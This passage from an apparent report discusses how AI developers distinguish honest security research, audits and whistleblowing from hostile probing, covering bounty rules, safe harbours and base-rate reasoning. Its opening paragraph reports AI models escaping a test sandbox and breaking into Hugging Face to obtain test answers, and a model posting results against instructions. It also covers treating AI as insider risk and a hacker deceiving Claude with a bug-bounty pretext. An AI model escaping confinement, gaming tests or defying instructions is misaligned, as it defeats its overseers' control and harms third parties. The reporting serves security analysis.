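AI agents have also probed security without anyone telling them to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability, with their safeguards removed, had left their isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. A day earlier, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI had disclosed that an unreleased model posted test results publicly against its instructions. No person planned a theft in either case, though Hugging Face's defenders would have had little reason to guess that from an intrusion. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose that government agencies and contractors treat AI models in high-stakes work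 as possible insider risks, because the models have authorised access and may act against the organisation's wishes. They recommend testing each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if it evaded both. Much of their evidence comes from controlled experiments, which they acknowledge don't show how models will behave in ordinary use. The analogy with human insiders is also incomplete, because an agent has no debts, grievances or new job waiting. A developer therefore has to judge it mainly by what it does, such as searching for credentials that its task doesn't require.

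## How does legitimate research differ from an attacker's probing?

Legitimate researchers also scan a developer's servers, try to get past its safeguards and ask its staff awkward questions, because they too want to know whether the defences work. The developer can't see what someone intends, but it can often see whether anyone agreed to the work beforehand, how far the person went, and whether they reported what they found.

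### Who asks honestly, and what they need

Red teams probe more aggressively than other legitimate researchers. They have the developer's permission to attack it and find weaknesses, so they may log in with somebody else's password or call the support desk under a false name. An employee who takes such a call can't tell it from a real attack and should report it. The manager who ordered the exercise can then explain that it was a test.

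Vulnerability researchers look for flaws in other people's software, often for rewards that companies pay through bug bounty programmes. They need to know which systems they may test and where to send a report. The large developers publish both, so researchers rarely need to ask an employee for information.

Outside evaluators test a developer's models or investigate its accidents, as the research organisation METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They need access to the models, records of what happened, and staff who can explain those records. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that rigorous testing often requires more than ordinary access, such as access to the raw scores behind a model's choice of each word. A thief trying to reconstruct a model might want those scores too, but an evaluator can usually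 study them on the developer's own computers.

Auditors and regulators check whether a company does what it has promised. They need proof that a control exists and has worked, which is mostly about the past. For example, a record of last quarter's approvals shows whether two people signed off each request for access to weights, and next weekend's staff schedule would not help them check this.

Journalists and critics want to know whether the company's public statements are true, who inside knew about a problem, and what management did. They may need enough detail to be sure a weakness existed, but not enough to use it. Worried employees often already know about the weakness and want to find out whether anyone is fixing it.

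Legitimate researchers don't need to keep a copy of unreleased weights, or to know an engineer's address or the hours when nobody reads the alerts. A red team might look for those hours, but it would report them to the developer.

### Why the marks of honest work are hard to fake

Attackers can easily claim to be authorised. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* (2026) quotes a post saying that the hacker told Claude the work was for a bug bounty. A developer whose own systems are being probed can check such a claim better than a chatbot can, because any genuine authorisation came from the developer. Its security team can look up the contract or call the person who supposedly approved the test.

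An agreed scope lists the systems, methods and dates that the research covers. Thieves can stay inside it for a while, but most of what they want to steal is outside it. Under the May 2026 terms of its bug bounty, Anthropic doesn't reward physical break-ins, attacks that involve an insider, or deception of staff, and it forbids researchers from phishing any employee or contractor. Someone who uses a false story to get information out of an Anthropic engineer is therefore breaking the programme's rules, even if they really are a participant.

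Anthropic also makes participants' identities easier to check. They must register their test accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the company that hosts the programme, and include their HackerOne name in their requests. The name alone is weak evidence of who sent a request, so the security team should confirm any surprising activity with the person named.

Some honest research involves false identities. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that effective research on computer systems often requires some impersonation, which can expose researchers to criminal charges. A researcher might, for example, open accounts as several kinds of customer to see whether a chatbot treats them differently. That researcher deceives a machine but, unlike a thief, can give their real name to anyone at the company who asks.

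Honest testers also stop once they have shown that a flaw exists. Thieves who want data can't do the same without giving up the theft. Stopping is weaker evidence of honesty in someone who may only want to learn how the defences work, because they could stop at the same point and keep the knowledge for later.

A thief who reports a flaw loses the use of it, since the developer will fix it. But one report doesn't show that everything else the person did was legitimate. The ShinyHunters affiliate mentioned earlier claimed bounties from companies they had also extorted.

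A false auditor might use the names of a real accounting firm and a real customer, and could easily seem genuine in a single email. An audit normally begins with a contract that names the auditor, the systems and the period under review, and the developer can check that it exists by calling its usual contact at the customer. The warning signs are reluctance to allow that call, a deadline too short to make it, and questions about current security gaps instead of last year's records. An impostor who asked only ordinary audit questions would learn only what developers already tell many customers.

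### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI intends its bug bounty rules, published on the platform Bugcrowd, to "help us distinguish between good-faith hacking and malicious attacks". They have much in common with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a flaw | Do no more than the minimum needed to show that it exists | Stop testing if it exposes other people's data |
| Data found on the way | Keep none of it, and report any accidental access | Report it immediately and delete all copies |
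| Accounts | Never compromise anyone else's | Use only your own unless OpenAI authorises more |
| Publication | Wait for Anthropic's written confirmation | Wait for OpenAI's permission, which it aims to give within 90 days |
| Payment | Never make it a condition of disclosure | Disclose unconditionally, without threats or extortion |

Both companies promise a safe harbour, meaning they will not take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Anthropic generally presumes that people who follow its guidelines are acting in good faith, but reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone is.

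These programmes cover flaws in software. A researcher who jailbreaks a model, getting it to produce forbidden content, has to report it separately, through a form at OpenAI or by email at Anthropic. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a second bounty for safety problems, which excludes jailbreaks except in occasional private campaigns but does pay for ways to make a model reveal proprietary information about its reasoning. As described earlier, a company preparing to distil Claude sent thousands of test requests in search of much the same thing, so the requests alone might not show whether a researcher or a copier sent them. After finding a method that works, a researcher reports it to the developer, while a copier starts using it on a large scale.

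### Good faith in American law

Since 2022, U.S. federal prosecutors have had instructions not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines good faith as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Violating a website's terms of service isn't enough for a federal charge. Calling the work research doesn't excuse bad faith, such as looking for flaws in order to extort the owner.

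The definition depends partly on what people do with the information afterwards, so a developer often can't apply it while the probing is under way. The policy also gives researchers limited protection. Legal experts quoted in Krebs on Security's *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (2022) warned that defendants can't rely on it in court and that it doesn't stop companies from suing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, someone testing a chatbot for bias may not be looking for a security flaw.

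### Safe harbours, and the research that doesn't happen

Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI companies' terms of service, written to deter misuse, also deterred people who were trying to help. They knew of accounts suspended during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often, including repeated suspensions of an artist who was investigating whether its images copied existing works. The lost subscriptions can quickly add up to hundreds of dollars.

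"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two commitments for developers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal when it did. The paper puts the most weight on ensuring that the company is not the only judge of good faith.

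Attackers would call themselves researchers to claim safe-harbour protection. Longpre and colleagues argued that this protection should therefore depend on conduct, judged afterwards, so anybody who stole data or kept a flaw secret would lose it. They acknowledged that a technical safe harbour is harder, because a company has to tell researchers from attackers before it can decide which accounts not to suspend. They suggested letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers and issue them access keys. Each organisation would answer for misuse of its keys, so the developer would know whom to contact.

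The evidence suggests that fear deters some researchers, but nobody knows how much research it prevents, because studies that were never started can't be counted. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations with people in the field and admitted that their sample was skewed, since it left out anyone fear had already driven away. Other accounts agree with theirs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds that some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, many researchers who find flaws don't report them, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several.

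In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed a system for reporting flaws. According to MIT News, it would include standard report forms, channels at the big AI companies for receiving reports from outsiders, and a way to share reports of a flaw with all the providers it affects. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI says the forms would come with good-faith rules taken from cybersecurity, such as protecting users' privacy and doing them no harm.

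Developers have adopted some of the 2024 proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found no major developer with comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. Anthropic's 2026 terms keep the "sole discretion" wording that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024.

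HackerOne (2026) published a voluntary, standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers whom third parties sue. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled their own programmes more tightly. A shared reporting system called FLARE-AI followed in July, but Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, said it delivered reports to only a few organisations at that stage. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, wrote that people who discover jailbreaks still lack a safe and reliable way to tell the companies.

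*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends similar protection for auditors against both lawsuits and account suspensions, provided they disclose responsibly and take no sensitive information away. Developers could promise this in contracts now, without waiting for a law. They would also benefit, because their security teams would have fewer unexplained cases to investigate if honest testers worked under known names and within an agreed scope.

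### Tests that went further than the rules

In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains that the accounts could reach OpenAI's internal code. To prove this without reading anything sensitive, the researchers used an employee's account to submit a proposed change to the code, then stopped. India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem on its side in about 14 hours and paid them $6,500.

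On a strict reading, the team broke OpenAI's rules. They used accounts that weren't theirs, and their route began in another company's forum software, which OpenAI said was outside its bounty. Until their report arrived, the activity would have looked much like a theft in progress. OpenAI thanked them anyway, presumably because they had taken as little as possible and told the company promptly.

In October, researchers at Cathedral, a start-up that sells cybersecurity services to the US government, tested Anthropic's security through its bug bounty. They tried for several days to break in directly and failed. They then used AI agents, which got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said they did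 not reach source code or weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off access the same day.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice, according to Inc. Russia's summary of The Washington Post's reporting. They disagree about how much Cathedral looked at and how much it disclosed, which outsiders can't settle without the logs. Nobody disputes who Cathedral was or that the programme invited outside testers.

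Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells protection against the kind of attack it demonstrated, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and thought they were serious, so the test may have been useful even if Cathedral broke the rules. AI agents also make it harder to guarantee the restraint that developers ask for, because an agent can open many documents before a human tester decides the point is proved.

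### Holding Anthropic to its own words

Critics can question a company's security without touching its systems. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules for adding safeguards as its models become more capable, Anthropic promised that certain models would be highly protected against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. One critic publicly argued that Anthropic was breaking this promise because its models run in data centres belonging to companies such as Amazon and Google, where an executive could order people with physical access to the machines to copy the weights.

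An Anthropic employee replied that the policy didn't cover this threat because it excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. The employee thought this included data centre staff. The critic answered that nobody outside Anthropic read "insider" that way, and that the wider reading would expand the group from perhaps 50 to 100 people to between 2,000 and 3,000. The employee doubted that the threat added much risk while Anthropic's main worry was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, but promised to push for clearer wording.

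The critic had a point about the wording, since few readers would expect a promise about corporate espionage to exclude some of the industry's largest corporations. But the critic also guessed there was only about a 6 percent chance that any of the cloud companies would think such a theft worth the risk within a year.

The critic made a pointed argument about a possible gap in a developer's defences, using published documents and writing publicly. The critic asked whom a promise covered, and the answer helps the public judge the company. A thief would instead want to know which data-centre employees have access, which would have added nothing to the argument.

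### Employees who raise the alarm

Worried employees can look more like thieves than outside critics do, because they know where the security gaps are and want to discuss them. In November 2026 five people familiar with the matter told Reuters about years of internal complaints at OpenAI, including about the wide access to code described earlier. Three said that the company hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which staff often modified for their own work. Some who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The Indian Express carried the report with OpenAI's reply that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled places and now reviews its tools regularly. One of the sources said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

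These employees took their concerns to the company's leaders and board, who could fix the problems. A thief gains nothing by reporting a security gap to the people responsible for it, and risks having it closed. Talking to Reuters carried some risk, because foreign spies could read the published account, but the article describes weaknesses only in general terms, without enough detail to exploit one.

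The best-known warning came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing future AI from causing serious harm. In early 2023 a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging and took details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. It didn't tell the FBI either. Its executives thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to a foreign government, so they didn't treat the breach as a national security matter. Later that year Aschenbrenner gave some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that the company was doing too little to keep out foreign spies.

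OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), which carries the original New York Times report, gives both versions. Aschenbrenner said the company had dismissed him for leaking other information outside it, but that the real motive was political. A spokesperson said that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation", and that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined. Both accounts agree that he took his warning about spies to the board. Each could be partly right about the firing, since OpenAI could have had a genuine complaint about a leak and also been glad to lose a critic.

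A similar dispute broke out in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

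Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers say they cleared their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. OpenAI says its investigation found more than the researchers admit in their letter, but it generally keeps employment matters private and has not published the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the three went too far or the company changed its mind about what it had allowed. The researchers also warned in their letter that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, some may also hesitate to report a security problem.

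Bug bounty hunters can read their rules before they start, but an employee who deals with an outside evaluator often has only a general confidentiality policy and a manager's encouragement. If the developer wrote down in advance which records the evaluator may see and who can approve exceptions, honest staff could show that they had followed the rules, and a spy who claimed to be helping an evaluation would have to explain any request for other records.

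## How strong is a suspicious question as evidence?

An honest tester can usually show who approved the work, but a security team seldom has that proof when a question first arrives, so it can only estimate how likely the asker is to be hostile. The estimate depends on how often hostile people ask such questions, how often innocent people do, and the base rate, which is the share of hostile people among everyone who makes contact. The base rate is easy to forget, but when it is very low, most people who ask may still be innocent, even if hostile people are much more likely to ask.

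### An invented example

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, combines the three numbers:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of hostile contacts showing the indicator ÷ share of innocent contacts showing it)

Nobody has published the relevant rates for an AI developer, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose that one contact in 1,000 is hostile, and that some indicator, such as asking for narrow operational detail, appears in 60 percent of hostile contacts and 2 percent of innocent ones. The indicator is 30 times as common among hostile contacts, so seeing it multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 30. Those odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 30 to 999, which is a probability of 30 ÷ 1,029, or about 3 percent.

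In a group of 100,000 contacts, 100 would be hostile, and 60 of those would show the indicator. So would 2 percent of the 99,900 innocent contacts, or 1,998 people. The security team would end up with a list of 2,058 people, 60 of whom are hostile.

Suppose there is a second indicator, equally strong and independent of the first. About 36 hostile and 40 innocent contacts show both, so the probability that such a contact is hostile rises to 47 percent. With a third indicator of the same kind, about 22 hostile contacts and fewer than one innocent contact show all three, and the probability rises to 96 percent. These figures change a great deal with the base rate, as the table shows.

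| Base rate (invented) | One indicator | Two independent indicators | Three independent indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 47% | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 8% | 73% |

A developer doesn't know which row it is in, and different kinds of contact probably belong in different rows. A stranger who writes to an engineer on a networking site is probably more likely to be a spy than an auditor for a long-standing customer is. A question that deserves a routine answer when the auditor asks it could therefore deserve attention when the stranger does.

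An indicator is strong evidence mainly when it is rare among innocent people. In the example, if all hostile contacts showed the indicator instead of 60 percent, the probability that a contact showing it is hostile would rise only from 3 to 5 percent. If 0.2 percent of innocent contacts showed it instead of 2 percent, the probability would rise to 23 percent. A false employer's name is therefore stronger evidence than an interest in logging, since many honest people ask about logs and few invent an employer. The absence of an indicator proves little, because 40 of the 100 hostile contacts in the example don't show it.

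A 3% chance that someone is hostile can still be worth acting on. Checking all 2,058 people on the list for half an hour each would take about 1,030 hours, or 17 hours for each hostile contact found, which is little time to spend if one of them is planning to steal a model. But a team that treated everyone on the list as a thief would mistreat about 33 innocent people for each guilty one.

### Indicators that overlap

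Analysts can multiply indicators like this only if the indicators are independent, meaning that innocent people who show one are no more likely than other innocent people to show another, and the same holds among hostile people. Real indicators are rarely independent. For example, a journalist who wants precise detail will probably also persist after a refusal, and may not say who else is involved in the story, because all three behaviours are part of the job.

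Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of the innocent people who show the first indicator also show the second, as do 80 percent of the hostile ones. Then 48 hostile and about 599 innocent contacts on the list of 2,058 show both. The probability that such a contact is hostile is 7 percent instead of 47. A third indicator that overlaps to the same degree raises the probability to only 18 percent instead of 96.

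Analysts can also count one piece of evidence several times without noticing. For example, a question about who approves access this weekend is narrowly detailed, concerns a present circumstance, and may not fit the asker's job. An analyst could record these as three warning signs, even though they all come from a single question.

Multiplying the figures for separate signs can occasionally understate the danger. Honest people who want a detailed answer usually give their real name, because they want the developer to reply. A detailed question under a false name is therefore probably even rarer among innocent people than the separate figures suggest. Research on terrorism also suggests that combinations matter. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Suspicious Preoperational Activities and Law Enforcement Interdiction of Terrorist Plots*, found that the link between a behaviour and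 the chance of police stopping a plot depended on what else the plotters had done. They studied only people involved in terrorism, so their results don't show which combinations separate terrorists from everyone else.

### What the defence industry's reports can show

The best-known figures come from American defence contractors. In fiscal year 2024, DCSA received more than 32,000 suspicious contact reports and identified more than 2,700 attempts to obtain protected information or technology, equal to about 8 percent of the reports. Its officials have given other figures in speeches. *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (ALXnow, 2025) reports that the agency's director, David Cattler, considered 3,000 to 4,000 of the 32,000 reports serious. A day later, Matthew Redding, who oversees industrial security at the agency, spoke of 30,000 suspicious contacts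 a year and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports, according to *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* (Vergun, 2025).

The share therefore ranges from 8 to 17 percent, depending on who is counting and whether they count attempts, serious reports or credible ones. In each case the agency's analysts made the judgement, usually without a trial or confession to confirm it, so they may have dismissed some hostile contacts and counted some that were not hostile.

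Even a precise share wouldn't be a base rate for hostile contacts, because contractors report only the contacts that already struck somebody as odd. If one contact in 1,000 were hostile, as in the example, contractors would have to be about 92 times as likely to report a hostile contact as an innocent one for 8 percent of their reports to be genuine. The share alone can't show whether contractors are that good at spotting hostile contacts or such contacts are more common than one in 1,000.

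A file of reports also leaves out hostile contacts that nobody reported, such as a fake job interview that an employee would rather not mention. People's willingness to report varies with what they see. START's *New report examines likelihood of people reporting terrorism-related activity* describes a 2014 survey of 1,392 American adults. Of the situations in the survey, they were most likely to call the police after overhearing a conversation about planting explosives, and least likely after learning what somebody was reading. Questions about a building's locks probably fall somewhere in between. If so, the file will overrepresent dramatic incidents.

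For an AI developer, the 8 percent figure mainly suggests that reviewing reports will take a lot of work. The agency sets aside more than nine in ten reports from contractors, even though their staff are trained in what to report. A developer with a new reporting scheme should expect to set aside at least as large a share.

### How often attackers probe first

The share of hostile people who show an indicator is easier to study than the share of innocent people who do, because researchers can look back at known attackers. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, did this to test the American standard on suspicious activity described earlier. Its *Validation of the Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting (SAR) Initiative* (2014) covers 351 terrorism cases from 1972 to 2013. For 303 of them, the researchers searched court records and news reports for everything the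 attackers had done beforehand, and found 2,541 separate behaviours.

| Behaviour before the attack | Number found | Share of all 2,541 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring materials | 497 | 20% |
| Acquiring weapons | 380 | 15% |
| Making a threat | 374 | 15% |
| Misrepresentation | 334 | 13% |
| Acquiring expertise | 196 | 8% |
| Surveillance | 160 | 6% |
| Recruiting | 70 | 3% |
| The other nine categories in the standard, including eliciting information and testing security | 21 | 1% |
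| Behaviours outside the standard, mostly meetings, phone calls, emails and travel | 509 | 20% |

Probing is rare in these cases. Even if all 21 behaviours in the small remaining group were questions or tests of security, and each came from a different case, only 7 percent of the cases would include one. Replacing 60 percent with 7 percent in the invented example would lower the probability after one indicator from 3 percent to about a third of one percent.

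That would probably be too low, because records leave out most questions. A court needs to know who bought the explosives, and nobody may remember what the buyer asked a receptionist two months earlier. Terrorists also need less information than thieves do. They can learn a lot about a building by standing across the street, and surveillance was far more common than any behavior in the group that includes questions. Someone who wants model weights can't see from the street where they are stored. But an insider who already has permission to open the files, as most did in the older studies of insider theft, may not need to ask anything.

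The second database gives some idea of how much goes unnoticed. In 48 cases the researchers found 255 behaviours that matched the standard, and judged that someone else could have observed 121 of them. People noticed or reported 72 of those 121. Witnesses picked up 45 percent of the observable behaviours that aren't crimes in themselves, a group that includes questions and tests of security, compared with almost 90 percent of the criminal ones.

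Plotters who made threats, watched their targets, or acquired weapons, materials or expertise were significantly less likely to complete an attack. Perhaps those behaviours gave them away, or perhaps careless plotters do more things that leave a trace. The 2018 study by Gruenewald and colleagues found that false documents were associated with success. A good pretext may therefore protect most of the people who use one and still be strong evidence when somebody discovers it.

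The word "validation" in START's title has misled some readers. Crime Stoppers USA's briefing *Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting (SAR) Initiative (NSI)* (2017) said that research had validated the behaviours as an effective way to detect preparations for terrorism. In the full report behind the START summary, Gruenewald, Parkin and colleagues said that their data could help confirm that the categories include things terrorists often do, but could not assess whether those things predict terrorism, because the sample included no innocent people. Millions of people buy fertiliser or photograph bridges, and a study of terrorists alone can't show how common such behaviour is among innocent people.

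### What happens to the reports

Government records might have filled that gap if anyone had tracked what came of the reports. *Information Sharing* (2013), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, found that the number of terrorism-related reports available to police across the country had grown from 3,256 in January 2010 to 27,855 in October 2012. The FBI had opened more than 1,200 investigations based on them, roughly one for every 23 reports.

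The FBI didn't systematically track how many of the reports had led to arrests or helped to stop a plot, because it kept its investigations in a separate system. So nobody could say what share of the reports had been right. The Department of Homeland Security judged 69 percent of a sample of 3,044 reports to be useful or potentially useful, but it was assessing whether they met the standard and contained enough detail for analysts to use, so a careful description of a harmless tourist could qualify.

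The auditors contacted seven state and city intelligence centres, and officials at all of them wanted to know what became of the reports they sent in. At four, staff didn't know that the FBI already had a way of telling them. Without that feedback, people who report suspicious behaviour can't learn which of their reports are false alarms, so they are likely to keep raising the same ones.

GAO does describe a case in which a report helped. In July 2011 two US Marines in Seattle said that a driver had seemed to look at their government licence plate and then tried to run them off the road. Taken alone, this could have been road rage. But the FBI was already investigating the driver, who had recently been in contact with a man charged over a foiled plot to attack a military site in the city. Police arrested the driver two months later for assaulting the Marines. The investigation had already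 raised the odds that the driver was a threat, so a single incident counted for much more than it would have against a stranger.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The April 2026 firebomb attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is one of the few recent attacks on an AI developer for which investigators have published a detailed account. The Justice Department alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Altman.

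The FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) writes in the *Criminal Complaint* that the firebombing happened at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April and burned the top of a driveway gate, and that Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a version of his manifesto to people at his former college the same day.

The complaint mentions no questions to staff, no test of the doors and no earlier visit. That isn't strong evidence that none happened, because Villalobos says she included only the facts needed to justify an arrest. But the plan she describes required little inside knowledge. It needed two addresses, and the attacker allegedly carried a list of them.

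There were other warnings in what he wrote and said. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, told reporters that he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but the group described one as ambiguous, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes a post from early December that said "it's time to actually act". A moderator then warned him that he would be banned for calls for violence. Between January and March he published six long essays, one of which praised warriors willing to kill for their ideas.

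He had also been more explicit months before the attack, when he told the producers of a podcast that he had considered "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. In the recorded interview he then called such violence impractical and not worth it. Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026) relays the account from The Wall Street Journal.

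These signs look much stronger in hindsight than they could have at the time. Campaigners often say it's time to act, and most mean a march or a letter. His remark to the podcast's producers was more alarming, but he had taken it back. The forum's moderators, his readers and the producers each had only part of the picture, and none of them worked for OpenAI. Of START's categories, the warnings were closest to threats, which its researchers found before attacks far more often than they found questions. Even if OpenAI's receptionists and engineers had reported every odd question that spring, they might have learned nothing about him.

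Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, and in July the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). An FBI official called the attack planned and targeted. If the defence is right about his state of mind, his behaviour is an even poorer guide to how a professional thief would prepare.

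### Suspicion of innocent people

When the base rate is low, most of the people an indicator picks out are innocent, so a security team has to consider how its suspicion affects them. HSToday, an American homeland security publication, carried a defence of a "bias toward action", a policy of investigating even a single reported indicator of terrorism. Under the invented numbers, about 97 of every 100 such investigations would concern innocent people. The policy might still be right for suspected bomb plots, if the first step is a brief check and the person never learns of it.

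People reported as suspicious often find out. In 2004, security guards in Boston stopped the photographer James Prigoff, then in his seventies, from taking pictures of a gas tank famous for its painted rainbow. A counterterrorism agent later came to his home in California. In 2014, Prigoff and four other men sued the federal government with the help of civil liberties groups. They objected that the standard for reporting suspicious activity let police keep and share records on people without reasonable suspicion of a crime. A federal appeals court ruled for the government in 2019.

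Records can stay on file after the suspicion has been cleared. When GAO examined the system, reports in which the FBI had found no link to terrorism could stay in one of its databases for 180 days. Some of the state and city centres required deletion as soon as a report had no further value, and many centres were choosing not to share all their reports with the FBI's system automatically. A private company's files raise the same problem with less outside scrutiny, and an engineer named in an old security report may lose a promotion without learning why.

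The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, did more serious damage. It was meant to counter economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, but in some of its best-known cases prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose links with China. They charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The University of Tennessee dismissed the engineer Anming Hu after his indictment. A jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. But a jury did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme.

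An earlier case is closer to probing because it involved technical conversation. In 2015 federal agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, and prosecutors accused him of sending colleagues in China the design of an American device called a pocket heater. Other physicists explained that the drawings in his emails showed something else, and prosecutors dropped the charges within months. Investigators who couldn't judge the contents had mistaken detailed technical exchanges with a foreign colleague for theft, and nearly every AI researcher has had exchanges of that kind.

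When the department ended the initiative, Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had seen no sign of bias in its decisions. But he accepted that grouping cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Avoiding the same impression is fairer to AI developers' staff, and it also has a practical benefit, because many AI researchers come from China and those who expect suspicion are less likely to tell the security team when a stranger approaches them.

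### Behaviour and origin

Defenders of reporting systems reply that the criteria should describe what people do. APCO International's *Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting Initiative* summarises the training for American police as "the what, not the who". Under the standard, officers shouldn't base a report solely on factors such as race, ethnicity or religion, which leaves room for origin to count alongside something else.

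Behaviour is also a more accurate filter than region in a numerical comparison. Suppose that 43 percent of hostile contacts with an AI developer came from East Asia and the Pacific, the share that DCSA reported for defence contractors, and that 20 percent of its honest contacts did too. Among 100,000 contacts, 100 of them hostile, a filter on region would pick out 43 hostile people and 19,980 innocent ones. The behavioural indicator in the invented example picked out 60 hostile people and 1,998 innocent ones, a tenth of the false alarms.

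A security analyst could argue for considering origin alongside behaviour. On the same figures, that would raise the probability after one behavioural indicator from 3 to about 6 percent. However, the 43 percent comes from contacts that contractors chose to report, and if they are quicker to suspect people from Asia, the figure partly reflects their suspicion. The analyst would learn much more by calling the asker's supposed employer, and the call, unlike the asker's birthplace, could clear an honest person. American law also generally forbids employers to treat staff differently because of their national origin.

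Rules about behaviour don't prevent discrimination if people apply them unevenly. Suppose Chinese-born engineers and other engineers ask the same questions about other teams' work, but colleagues report half of the first group's questions and a tenth of the second's. The security team's files will then hold five times as many reports per head about Chinese-born engineers, each describing a real question that fits the criteria. An analyst looking for patterns in those files would seem to find that origin predicts probing.

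## How can a developer notice probing, and what should it do next?

A security team that relies on colleagues' reports learns only what they noticed and chose to pass on. Developers can also compare access logs with people's normal work, review queries to internal assistants, plant decoys, search rooms, and ask recruiters and suppliers what they have seen. Each of these methods misses some probing and flags some innocent people.

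### Reports, logs and queries

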